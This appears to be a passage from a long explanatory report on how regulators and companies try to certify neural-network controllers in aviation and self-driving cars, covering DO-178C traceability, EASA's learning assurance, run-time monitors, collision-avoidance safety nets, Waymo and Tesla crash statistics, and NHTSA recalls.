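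|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Major | much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Minor | slight inconvenience or extra work | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from past accident rates. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. That set a limit of one accident per ten million hours for all the systems together. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. Small private aircraft have looser limits.

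An engineer can use tests and service records to estimate how often a pump fails. Software does not wear out, and a faulty program goes wrong every time it meets the conditions that trigger the fault. Regulators therefore ask software developers to follow a process that gets stricter as the possible consequences get worse, instead of asking for a failure rate. The accepted standard for that process, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for level A software and 62 for level C.

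### From a requirement to a line of code

Much of DO-178C comes down to traceability. As Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. Suppose an aircraft must never extend its flaps above 200 knots. The chain might look like this:

1. System requirement: the flaps stay retracted above 200 knots.
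2. High-level software requirement: reject a command to extend them when the airspeed is above 200 knots.
3. Low-level requirement: compare the filtered airspeed with 200, and cancel the command if it is greater.
4. Source code: a line that makes this comparison.

Testers can then try 199, 200 and 201 knots. An inspector can follow the chain downwards to check that nothing is missing, and upwards to check that every line of code has a purpose. The upward check matters because unrequested code may behave unexpectedly.

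Suppose a trained network controls when the flaps extend. It may have learned to keep them retracted above 200 knots, but none of its parameters holds the number 200. Testers can still try 199 and 201 knots, but the speed at which the network's output changes may depend on altitude, aircraft weight, pitch and its other inputs. Testing every combination of ten values for each of five inputs would take 100,000 tests.

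The chain breaks at step 3. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing an industry standard for learned functions since 2019. The problem, according to the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is that the machine develops the low-level design, and engineers can't trace that design directly to a functional need.

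DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every branch both ways. A network's code is a short loop that multiplies and adds, so one input can run every statement and a few more can take every branch. Developers therefore learn almost nothing about the weights from reaching full coverage.

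### What testing alone would take

The obvious alternative is to fly the network for so long without a failure that nobody needs to trace the weights. If each trial fails with probability p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

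To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours with 95% confidence, a system must run for about three billion hours without a failure (−ln 0.05, or 2.996, times one billion). A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to log those hours. If one failure occurred during that time, the total required would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. After retraining the network, engineers would have to start the count again unless they could show that the old hours still applied.

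The public record of the X-62A's dogfights is tiny by comparison. Even if the safety pilot took over on none of the 21 test flights, the formula would only put the takeover rate below about 13 percent per flight. An agent that needed the safety pilot to take over on one flight in eight would still complete 21 flights without a takeover about 6 percent of the time.

Simulation could supply three billion hours of testing in under two weeks if it ran 1,000 times faster than real time on 10,000 processors at once. But the result would bound the rate of only those failures that the simulator can produce. MonoRace's simulator, for example, could not reproduce some of the drone's real crashes.

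Testing becomes more useful further down the table. A hundred aircraft could fly the 300,000 hours needed to test for a major failure in a single year. It is therefore reasonable to begin with functions at level C or below, where a few years of service could show whether the process had approved a function it should have rejected.

### Europe's learning assurance

A regulator can examine how a network's weights were produced even if nobody can trace them to a requirement. EASA proposed this approach in 2021 and called it "learning assurance". According to Aviation Today (2021), the agency wanted to move the burden of proof to the training data and the learning process, and expected the hardest part to be guaranteeing that a network performs well on data it was not trained on.

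EASA has developed the idea in a series of concept papers, which are guidance and not law. Conventional development follows a V: engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of each stage. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe EASA's version as the same V with extra phases for training and verifying the model, which turn it into a W. In outline:

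1. Define what the function must do, and its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it may operate.
2. Collect data that cover this domain, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. Train the network.
4. Test the trained network on data it has not seen.
5. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's processor, and test it again.
6. Install it in the wider system and check it against the original requirements.

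Step 5 may look redundant, but Lockheed Martin's simulated F-16 agents won or lost some fights depending on which processor ran them.

Step 4 must quantify how often the network may go wrong on new data. If it makes no errors on a million independent test cases, the formula above puts its true error rate below about 3 in a million. A collision-avoidance system that gives advice once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so this still allows one wrong decision about every 93 hours. Most wrong decisions would do no harm, but 93 hours is far short of a billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real flights, which is hard to show. Christensen and colleagues conclude that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, which also require stable behaviour across the whole domain, including under rare combinations of conditions.

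### How much authority a network may have

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by its relationship to the people using it:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- Level 1 helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide.
- Level 2 makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.
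- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

A learned flight controller is hard to classify on this scale. A pilot can watch the flight and switch the controller off, which suggests Level 2, but can't review commands that arrive hundreds of times a second. According to Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, Level 3 is split into 3A, in which people can override the system, and 3B, in which they can't. The controller might therefore be Level 2 or 3A, depending on how much a pilot can realistically oversee. EASA writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The person also needs suitable alerts and training, and a workable way to take over.

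On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on the subject, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. They are the agency's response to the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for high-risk AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the rules cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or work cooperatively with them (Level 2).

In *Navigating the Runway*, published by the training magazine Halldale, EASA explains that it will at first cap how critical an AI system's function may be, and that it does not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers may retrain a network on the ground and install the new version through a documented change process. *Christmas Challenge*, a summary on the drone blog 120magl, describes the cap as excluding systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is accurate, the proposed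 cap rules out a network with full authority over an airliner's control surfaces, whether or not a pilot is monitoring it.

Nobody can yet certify an aircraft under these rules. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that the rules form a general framework, which a second proposal must connect to the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA planned that second proposal for 2026. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March, and on 10 September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal.

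In the meantime, EASA can write special conditions, which are requirements for a single project that the existing rules don't cover. EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already using special conditions to apply its first two concept papers to certification projects. Those papers dealt with systems that support people such as pilots and air traffic controllers, so the projects are not precedents for a network that flies the aircraft.

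The agency's guidance already covers more than its proposed rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations in which the responsible person is remote or absent. It is the first of the concept papers to deal with controllers like Swift, MonoRace and the agents in the simulated F-16 dogfights, which were trained with reinforcement learning. EASA describes the draft as exploratory and took comments until 12 August.

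It is unclear how long approval might take. Mitchell reads EASA's plans to mean that the agency expects to approve Level 2 and 3A systems no earlier than 2035, and Level 3B systems in 2050. These dates fit poorly with a proposal that already covers Level 2.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to both the direction and the pace of AI certification. It wants people to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. These demands partly conflict, because conventional flight computers already move control surfaces without the pilot's approval, so a ban on all automatic action by learned functions would be stricter than the standard for other systems. The objection is stronger for choices that a pilot normally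 makes, such as where to fly, than for stabilising the aircraft.

### The industry standard and the American roadmap

Regulators usually set the goal and accept an industry standard as one way of meeting it. For learned functions, that standard is meant to be ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324. The committee's August 2025 slides describe a draft that keeps the existing standards and adds a process for the part of a system that contains the trained model. Engineers still have to assess what would happen if the function failed, and they can't use the new standard if that assessment requires anything stricter than level C.

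The first issue also covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. MonoRace's network was frozen in flight, but it would fall outside the first issue because it learned by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, which the committee left to a second issue. The ACAS Xu networks learned by copying a table, which counts as supervised learning. However, Christensen and colleagues write that wrong collision-avoidance advice could be catastrophic, which would put the networks above level C.

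Within those limits, the draft does not reconcile two views of safety. The committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and unqualified, but also writes that safety in machine learning is a matter of performance at thresholds and of accepting some error. A network that misreads one runway sign in 10,000 can be "correct" only if its requirement allows that many mistakes. The safety case then depends on someone justifying that error rate and on the rest of the aircraft tolerating the mistakes.

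The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it as under development, and Christensen and colleagues, writing later in 2026, call it forthcoming.

The FAA's 2024 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance is a plan for developing guidance, so manufacturers can't certify anything against it. The agency separates "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation. Engineers can test a learned system as a fixed version, but a learning system needs assurance for as long as it keeps changing. On NASA's F-15B, for example, the networks ended different flights with different weights. The FAA intends to start with low-risk uses and to draw on industry standards as they appear.

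| | Frozen network | Learning in operation | Acting without a pilot's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| European proposal (NPA 2025-07) | yes, with a cap on severity | no | yes at Level 2, under human oversight |
| Industry standard (ARP6983/ED-324), first issue | yes, if supervised and no higher than level C | no | no separate ban; the limit is severity |
| US roadmap | yes, starting with low-risk uses | a separate problem, not yet solved | no general rule |

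### Whether a pathway now exists

After the X-62A's dogfights, Valpiani of the Air Force Test Pilot School raised the concern that aircraft controlled by machine learning had no path to flight certification, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

In civil aviation, the industry draft excludes an agent that learns by reinforcement and controls the aircraft directly, both because of how it learns and because its failure could destroy the aircraft. The change has been in functions whose failure would be less severe. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that some learned functions, such as one that reads runway signs, can fit conventional processes up to level C. Developers also now have detailed drafts of the evidence a regulator is likely to want.

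Military airworthiness authorities do not have to wait for EASA or the FAA. But the VENOM F-16s are test aircraft with a pilot on board, and permission to test is much easier to get than approval for routine service.

### Giving the credit to a monitor

One way around the missing pathway is to certify the safeguards around the network rather than the network itself. ASTM International, another standards body, first published a standard for this method, F3269, in 2017. The method is called run-time assurance, and Guardrails uses it. The monitor, the switch and the backup controller must meet the software level that the hazard requires. The unverified function, which may be a neural network, does not have to meet that level, because the safety case does not rely on it working correctly.

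The arithmetic shows what this asks of the monitor. If the network does something dangerous r times an hour, and the monitor or backup fails to deal with it with probability q, the accident rate is roughly

rq + c

where c is the rate of faults that defeat both parts at once. A network that needs rescuing once every ten hours has r = 0.1, so even with c at zero, a limit of one in a billion hours requires q to be at most one in 100 million.

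Testing can't show that either. The tests of the F-16's ground-collision system only establish an upper bound of about one in 550 on its failure rate. With the same r, that would support a claim of one accident in 5,500 hours. The monitor has to get certification credit through DO-178C, which is possible only because it is conventional software whose code engineers can trace. If the monitor were a trained network, the original problem would return.

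The last term, c, can keep the accident rate too high however good the monitor is. If bad position data reach both the network and the monitor once in a million hours and cause an accident, no improvement to the monitor will get the rate below one in a million hours.

EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools used on the ground, and suggests in its conference paper that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The spacecraft framework of Hobbs and colleagues adds a second kind of monitor, a watchdog that observes the network's internal activity and tries to predict when its performance will degrade. Such warnings could reduce r, but they are not guaranteed to be correct, and the framework relies on run-time assurance to enforce hard limits.

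The objection to this approach is that it moves the problem into the monitor. Someone still has to define every dangerous state, and the monitor won't enforce a limit left off the list, as happened with airspeed in the Guardrails tests. The backup must also work in any state the network might put the aircraft in. This is hardest in the inner loop, where a bad command can upset the aircraft in a fraction of a second and the backup has to be a complete conventional flight controller.

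A certified backup controller that can fly the aircraft in all conditions also limits the network's value, because the network can then add efficiency or comfort but is never essential. If the network is meant to do what no conventional controller can, such as flying an aircraft with unforeseen damage, the backup cannot take over in those conditions. The monitor route therefore makes much more sense for a network that plans a path or chooses a manoeuvre than for one that keeps the aircraft stable.

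### Adding a table of the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues propose a different remedy for cases where engineers already know the right answers and use a network only to save memory. They work with HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source collision-avoidance systems based on early prototypes of the ACAS X family. Even the thinned ACAS Xu table is several times too big for a current flight management computer, which may have 512 megabytes of memory. A network fits easily but gets some entries wrong.

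Their solution, the safety net, is a list of those mistakes:

1. Treat the original table as the specification.
2. Train a network to reproduce it.
3. Run the network on every entry, and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong.
4. In flight, look in the stored list first, and use the network only if the situation is not there.

The combined system agrees with the table at every entry, however accurate the network is, but a less accurate network requires a longer list. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units and got at least 97 percent of the entries right. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

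The table provides much of what a network normally lacks, because it gives the requirement for each situation and the developers can test every one. Any analysis of how an aircraft behaves when it follows the table also applies to the network, as long as the aircraft's inputs match the table's entries.

The check covers only the table's entries, and real inputs usually fall between them. For an earlier safety net, other researchers divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification tools to check the network throughout each box. Their guarantee was stronger but covered a smaller range, because they fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters with no time left before vertical separation was lost. Christensen and colleagues also fixed the speeds, at 200 feet a second, but covered all the time values. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than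 theirs, so it remains to be shown that checking every entry and storing the mistakes would still be practical.

Engineers could close the gap between table entries by rounding each input to the nearest entry. But this would lose the smoothness that Julian and colleagues said gave their network its advantage over the table.

The safety net also shifts the problem to the table, because the system will perfectly reproduce any bad advice the table contains. That is still progress for collision avoidance, where engineers have spent years examining the tables. It doesn't help with a controller that learned by trial and error, because there is no table of correct answers to check it against. MonoRace's network, for example, has 24 inputs. With ten values for each input, a table would need 10²⁴ entries, and someone would first have to work out the correct motor commands for every one.

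## Learned driving systems on public roads

While aviation regulators are still writing rules for learned flight controllers, learned systems already steer and brake cars in ordinary traffic. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and the NVIDIA software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA are level 2 driver-assistance systems, which need a person to watch the road and take responsibility. Waymo's robotaxis are level 4, meaning they drive within a set area with nobody at the wheel. They had covered more than 200 million miles by August 2026.

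### What each network puts out

| | Tesla | NVIDIA in the Mercedes CLA | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | next steering angle and acceleration or braking | a path | a path |
| Automatic override | emergency braking | rule-based guardrails and a second driving stack | a separate validation layer that itself uses AI |
| Person who can take over at the wheel | driver | driver | none |

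Tesla's network comes closest to direct control. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes a single network that takes in video from eight cameras, sound, the route and the car's speed. Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, says it outputs roughly two numbers, the steering angle for the next time step and the acceleration or braking. It sends these to the car 36 times a second, so at motorway speed the car moves a little under a metre between commands. He mentions no conventional planner between the network and the car, but there could still be simple limits on the network's commands.

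The driver is the main safeguard for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the driver can end FSD by braking, steering or pressing a button. FSD also switches off after automatic emergency braking, when a camera is blocked, or when the driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention. If an inattentive driver still doesn't take over, the car sounds a chime, flashes its lights and slows to a stop. Tesla also runs robotaxis in Austin, and by early 2026 some of them carried no safety monitor. Those cars no longer have the main safeguard described in the manual, and Elluswamy did not explain what replaced it.

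A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) shows two complete driving systems side by side, an end-to-end network and a modular stack with separate perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails send the car's controls the network's plan if it is valid and a fallback plan if it is not. NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions that include automatic emergency braking. TechDefused reports that an evaluator selects which stack is active at any moment.

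The network on the end-to-end side is Alpamayo, which can also write out its reasoning in words. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that the first version has 10 billion parameters, which is large for a model in a car. The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reports that NVIDIA intended it to run in the cloud as a "teacher" for smaller models on board the car.

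*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains how the model describes a path. It does not list positions. For each tenth of a second it gives an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which is how sharply the path bends. In simplified form, the car's speed v, heading θ and position (x, y) then follow from

- next v = v + aΔt
- next θ = θ + κvΔt
- next x = x + v cos θ Δt, and next y = y + v sin θ Δt

where Δt is 0.1 seconds. At 15 m/s, a curvature of 0.01 per metre (a bend with a radius of 100 metres) turns the car by 0.86 degrees at each step. A network that listed positions could put one point directly beside the last, and no car can move sideways. The paper reports that using accelerations and curvatures led to better driving. Conventional low-level controllers then smooth the path and carry it out.

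Software can check a planned path much more thoroughly than a single command. It can test whether the next three seconds of the path cross a kerb or come too close to a cyclist. A single steering angle is harder to assess because whether it is dangerous depends largely on the commands that follow it.

NVIDIA's second stack is less rule-based than its description suggests, because the perception module described in NVIDIA's safety report combines conventional algorithms with more than 20 neural networks. Rules may determine how the car responds to a pedestrian, but networks still help detect the pedestrian. If both stacks miss the same person, the fallback plan is no better than the one it replaces. In the CLA, NVIDIA also adds cooperative steering between the driver and the system.

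Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver to take over. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three large components. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data and picks out objects. A second, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A third, the world decoder, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate validation layer then checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

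The validation layer resembles the monitor in run-time assurance, except that Waymo describes it as AI-based, which makes it much harder to verify. The world decoder produces both the paths and "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies heavily on those signals, a decoder error could produce a bad path and also keep the layer from detecting it. Waymo does not describe what the car does after the layer rejects a path, or how often this happens. The rejection rate would be a useful measure of how well the network drives by itself.

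All three companies avoid lengthy reasoning in the fastest decisions. Waymo finds models that combine vision and language too slow for real-time control. Elluswamy wants Tesla's network to reason at length only when a situation needs it. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) treats the written reasoning as the main source of delay in Alpamayo.

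### The case for end-to-end learning

In a modular system, a perception program turns sensor data into a list of objects, and a planner acts on the list. Engineers choose what goes on the list, and the planner can't use anything they leave out. Suppose the perception program estimates a 30 percent chance that a child is behind a parked van, but lists only objects with a probability above 50 percent. The planner then treats the road as empty and maintains the car's speed, although a careful driver would slow down.

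Engineers can add the probability to the list, but they would then have to add every other detail that might matter. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, calls the interface "very lossy". In one of his examples, FSD waited for the last of a flock of chickens at the roadside to cross. In another, it drove around geese that were standing still. To tell these cases apart, a modular system would need a way to report how the birds were moving their legs.

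End-to-end training removes the need to choose. Let s be the sensor data, z = p(s) what perception passes on, and u = q(z) the driving command. Training measures the driving error L and adjusts each weight w inside perception according to

dL/dw = (dL/du) · (du/dz) · (dz/dw)

Teslarati quotes Elluswamy as saying that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs," so perception learns to keep whatever information improves the driving. In a conventional modular system, perception learns to match human labels of objects, whether or not those labels help the car to drive.

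Judgement calls are another reason to learn from examples. A car may cross into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle if the road ahead is empty and the view is good. Writing this as code means setting separate penalties for splashing through water, being in the wrong lane and not seeing far enough. People make the choice easily, and a network can learn it from them.

The method also improves with data, at least in principle. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet can produce 500 years of driving a day, or about 4.4 million hours. Most of it is uneventful, so Tesla collects only unusual moments. In one example he shows, a car ahead began to spin, and FSD braked at about 4 m/s² before that car had hit anything. The early reaction is impressive, but braking for a car that then recovers can cause a rear-end collision. The value of such anticipation depends on how often it is wrong, which readers can't judge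 from a selection of successful clips.

A network trained on large amounts of data can still learn the wrong patterns. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input amounts to two billion tokens (small pieces of data), from which the network has to work out two numbers. Some patterns in that input will have coincided with braking in the training data without being a reason to brake. He also warns that a network can match recorded human driving very well and still drive badly. Small errors take the car into positions that the recordings rarely cover. Both Tesla and Waymo therefore test their networks in simulators where the car's actions change what happens next.

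This argument is weaker as a case for Tesla over Waymo, because Waymo also trains its model end to end. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes a way of training a network, which also works for a network made of several modules. Waymo's modules pass each other learned data as well as a readable list of objects, so the planner is no longer limited to the information in that list.

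### Locating faults and retraining

If a car with separate modules fails to stop for a pedestrian, engineers can check whether the perception module reported her, whether the prediction module forecast that she would step out, and whether the planner responded. If the car uses a single network, they have only the input video and two incorrect control outputs to examine. Elluswamy acknowledges that Tesla's old modular system was "so much easier to debug".

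To help engineers diagnose failures, Tesla trains the same network to produce other outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of the car's surroundings or an explanation in words. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian and she is missing from the map, engineers have a useful clue. If the map does show her, they know only that the network could represent her, not why it failed to brake. Written explanations are even weaker evidence. *Alpamayo-R1* includes examples of reasoning that contradicts what the car did.

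Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single large network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says, "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate." Waymo can check its object list against what was on the road, but the decoder also receives learned data that has no plain meaning. The check doesn't cover that data or show whether the decoder used the list.

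Retraining is the harder problem because engineers usually can't work out which situations it will affect, whereas a programmer who fixes one line of a conventional planner often can. The same problem arises with ACAS Xu.

Tesla tests each new network on replays of old failures. In one case, an earlier version drove too close to a pedestrian walking a dog, and the new one moved away sooner. This is a sensible test of that fault, but it doesn't show whether the new network has become worse at something else. The replay is also a simulation generated by another network, and it left out a stop sign from the original scene. Elluswamy says the sign was not the important detail. That may be true for a person watching the clip, but the sign's absence might also affect how a driving network responds.

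Waymo uses a program called the Critic to look for problems in driving on the road and in simulation. Engineers retrain the driving network on improved versions of poor decisions, and the new version must pass simulated tests and a safety review before release. Waymo writes that without a good Critic the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because Waymo builds the driving system, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model represents a type of object badly, all three could make mistakes with it.

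Frequent retraining also makes a crash record harder to apply to the current software. To support a claim of less than one serious crash in 10 million miles, a fleet must drive 30 million miles without a serious crash. At four million miles a week, this takes seven or eight weeks, and the company may have changed the software by then. The 200 million miles are therefore a record of the company and its methods over many software versions, and they don't guarantee the safety of the latest one.

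### Crash rates without a driver

Waymo claims that its cars have more than 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles and also supports large reductions, but some of the estimates are less precise.

In the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) compared 7.1 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles with human driving in the same places. The cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 80 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 2.8. For crashes reported to the police, their rate was 2.1 per million miles, 55 percent below the human benchmark of 4.68.

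The same group extended the comparison in 2025 to 56.7 million miles, driven up to the end of January that year. They matched the human figures by type of vehicle, type of road and location. The largest benefit was in collisions between vehicles at intersections:

| Intersection crashes | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96 percent | 87 to 99 percent |
| Airbag deployed | 91 percent | 76 to 98 percent |

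Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell by a statistically significant amount. None of the 11 crash types examined was significantly more common with Waymo.

The researchers worked for Waymo, which supplied the mileage data. The crash data came from federally required reports, which limits a company's ability to select favorable evidence. Differences in reporting also probably make Waymo look worse by comparison, because people often don't report minor crashes, while a driverless operator has to report many of them.

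Insurance claims offer a partial outside check. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, studied 25.3 million driverless miles. Based on Swiss Re's figures for human drivers, they expected 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims. With so few injury claims, chance alone makes the true reduction uncertain, from about 72 to 99 percent if the expected 26 is right. Swiss Re used its own data for the benchmark and has a financial interest in getting the risk right, but the study was not fully independent because Waymo staff took part.

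Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. The US road death rate is about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average driving would produce about 2.4 deaths in 200 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would be consistent with a rate as high as 1.5 per 100 million miles. City streets also differ from average roads. The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries is strong for the cities and conditions where they have driven, but it does not extend to snow, rural roads or another company's driving system.

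### Why supervised miles are different

Tesla's main claim is that its cars travel at least twice as far between collisions with FSD on as with manual driving. Elluswamy says this holds both on and off the highway. The FSD figure reflects a car and a driver working together, so it can't show how well the network would drive alone.

When a driver supervises the network, the recorded rate of crashes from its errors is the rate at which it makes errors that would cause a crash, multiplied by the fraction of those errors the driver fails to catch. If the network makes one such error every 10,000 miles and the driver misses one in 200, the car crashes once in two million miles. Without the driver, it would crash 200 times as often. A network that made one such error every million miles, with a driver who missed half of them, would have the same crash record. Driverless miles measure the network's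 error rate directly, unless another safeguard prevents some of the crashes.

The choice of when to use the system distorts the figures further. Drivers can keep FSD for easy trips and drive themselves when the traffic is difficult. Splitting the data into highway and other roads removes only part of this effect. Suppose that human drivers and FSD are equally safe, with 0.5 crashes per million miles on quiet suburban streets and 2 on busy city ones. If 90 percent of FSD's miles off the highway are on quiet streets and 40 percent of manual miles are, the rates come out as

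- FSD: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 crashes per million miles
- manual driving: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4 crashes per million miles

FSD would appear more than twice as safe without preventing a single crash.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, found a similar effect in Tesla's earlier figures for Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system. When he adjusted the figures for the roads on which people used Autopilot, most of its apparent advantage disappeared. This does not show that the claim for FSD is wrong, since FSD uses different software. To test that claim, outside researchers would need miles and crashes broken down by road, time of day, weather and driver, and a record of every takeover.

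The CLA's dual-stack system, which NVIDIA expected to reach US roads by the end of 2026, has no comparable crash record yet. The car's five-star Euro NCAP rating covers crash protection and active safety features such as emergency braking, but does not measure how often the end-to-end stack makes a dangerous decision.

### Federal investigations and recalls

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has examined driver-supervised systems repeatedly. These are some of the main cases up to late 2025:

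| Date | System | Action | Vehicles | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Tesla FSD Beta | recall | 363,000 | could break traffic laws, for example by going straight from a turn-only lane |
| December 2023 | Tesla Autopilot | recall | 2 million | too little to prevent misuse by drivers |
| October 2024 | Tesla FSD | investigation | 2.4 million | four crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal |
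| January 2025 | Ford BlueCruise | investigation upgraded | 129,000 | fatal night-time crashes into stationary vehicles |
| October 2025 | Tesla FSD | investigation | 2.9 million | 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes |

The vehicle counts include every car that had the system, and most of those cars had not crashed. The incident counts don't give a crash rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar events went unreported or exactly how many miles the cars drove under comparable conditions.

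NHTSA's Autopilot investigation is more informative about causes. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because Autopilot was not in use, another party was at fault, or the data were insufficient. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off automatic steering by moving the wheel. An easy override is essential in a supervised car, but the last group shows that it can cause crashes if the driver doesn't realise that automatic steering is off.

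Tesla's remedy for the 2023 Autopilot recall was a software update that added more warnings and checks on the driver. In April 2024, after cars with the update had crashed, NHTSA opened another inquiry to determine whether the update had worked.

Waymo recalled about 1,200 driverless cars in May 2025 after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, and about 3,000 that December because its cars had passed stopped school buses. Neither fault shows clearly in a comparison of injury rates. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous even if no child is crossing at the time, so cars with a good crash record still need checks on specific behaviour.

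### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, a carmaker declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards and can then sell them without NHTSA's prior approval. Most of those standards cover physical equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none tests whether a learned system drives competently in traffic. NHTSA can investigate after cars are on the road and require a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. States decide whether the cars may operate on their roads. California, for example, requires a permit for driverless cars.

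This system is nearly the opposite of the approach in civil aviation. It lets companies gather experience early and release improvements quickly, but other road users may encounter a fault before the regulator knows about it.

European countries use type approval. A manufacturer submits a vehicle or system to a national authority, which checks documents and tests before the manufacturer can sell it. Other countries in the scheme then accept the approval. Many of the technical requirements come from the United Nations, whose rules distinguish between systems according to who is responsible for driving:

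- **Regulation 157** covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on suitable roads and the driver must take back control when asked. It took effect in 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130.
- **Regulation 171** covers driver control assistance systems, such as FSD, in which the driver supervises throughout. It took effect in September 2024.
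- **A broader regulation for automated driving systems** would cover driverless cars without being limited to a single function such as lane keeping. The UN forum for vehicle rules scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The draft requires makers to present a safety case and have their safety management audited.

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully driverless systems since 2022, which initially covered up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. NVIDIA has set up an accredited laboratory to inspect its partners' systems against standards that include Regulations 157 and 171. The laboratory's reports can support an application, but the approval authority makes the decision.

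Type approval is hard to apply to a network that its maker retrains every few weeks. Under UN rules, a manufacturer has to assess whether a software update affects an existing approval, and get the approval extended if it does. That assessment may be simple for a change to a conventional speed limiter, but when an end-to-end network gets new weights, the maker cannot be confident that only a small part of the driving behaviour is affected. Requiring a full set of tests for each update would delay safety fixes along with all other changes, but an authority that accepted the maker's own regression tests would be relying on the same simulators and replayed failures that the maker used to develop the network.

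## How pilots and drivers come to rely on automatic control

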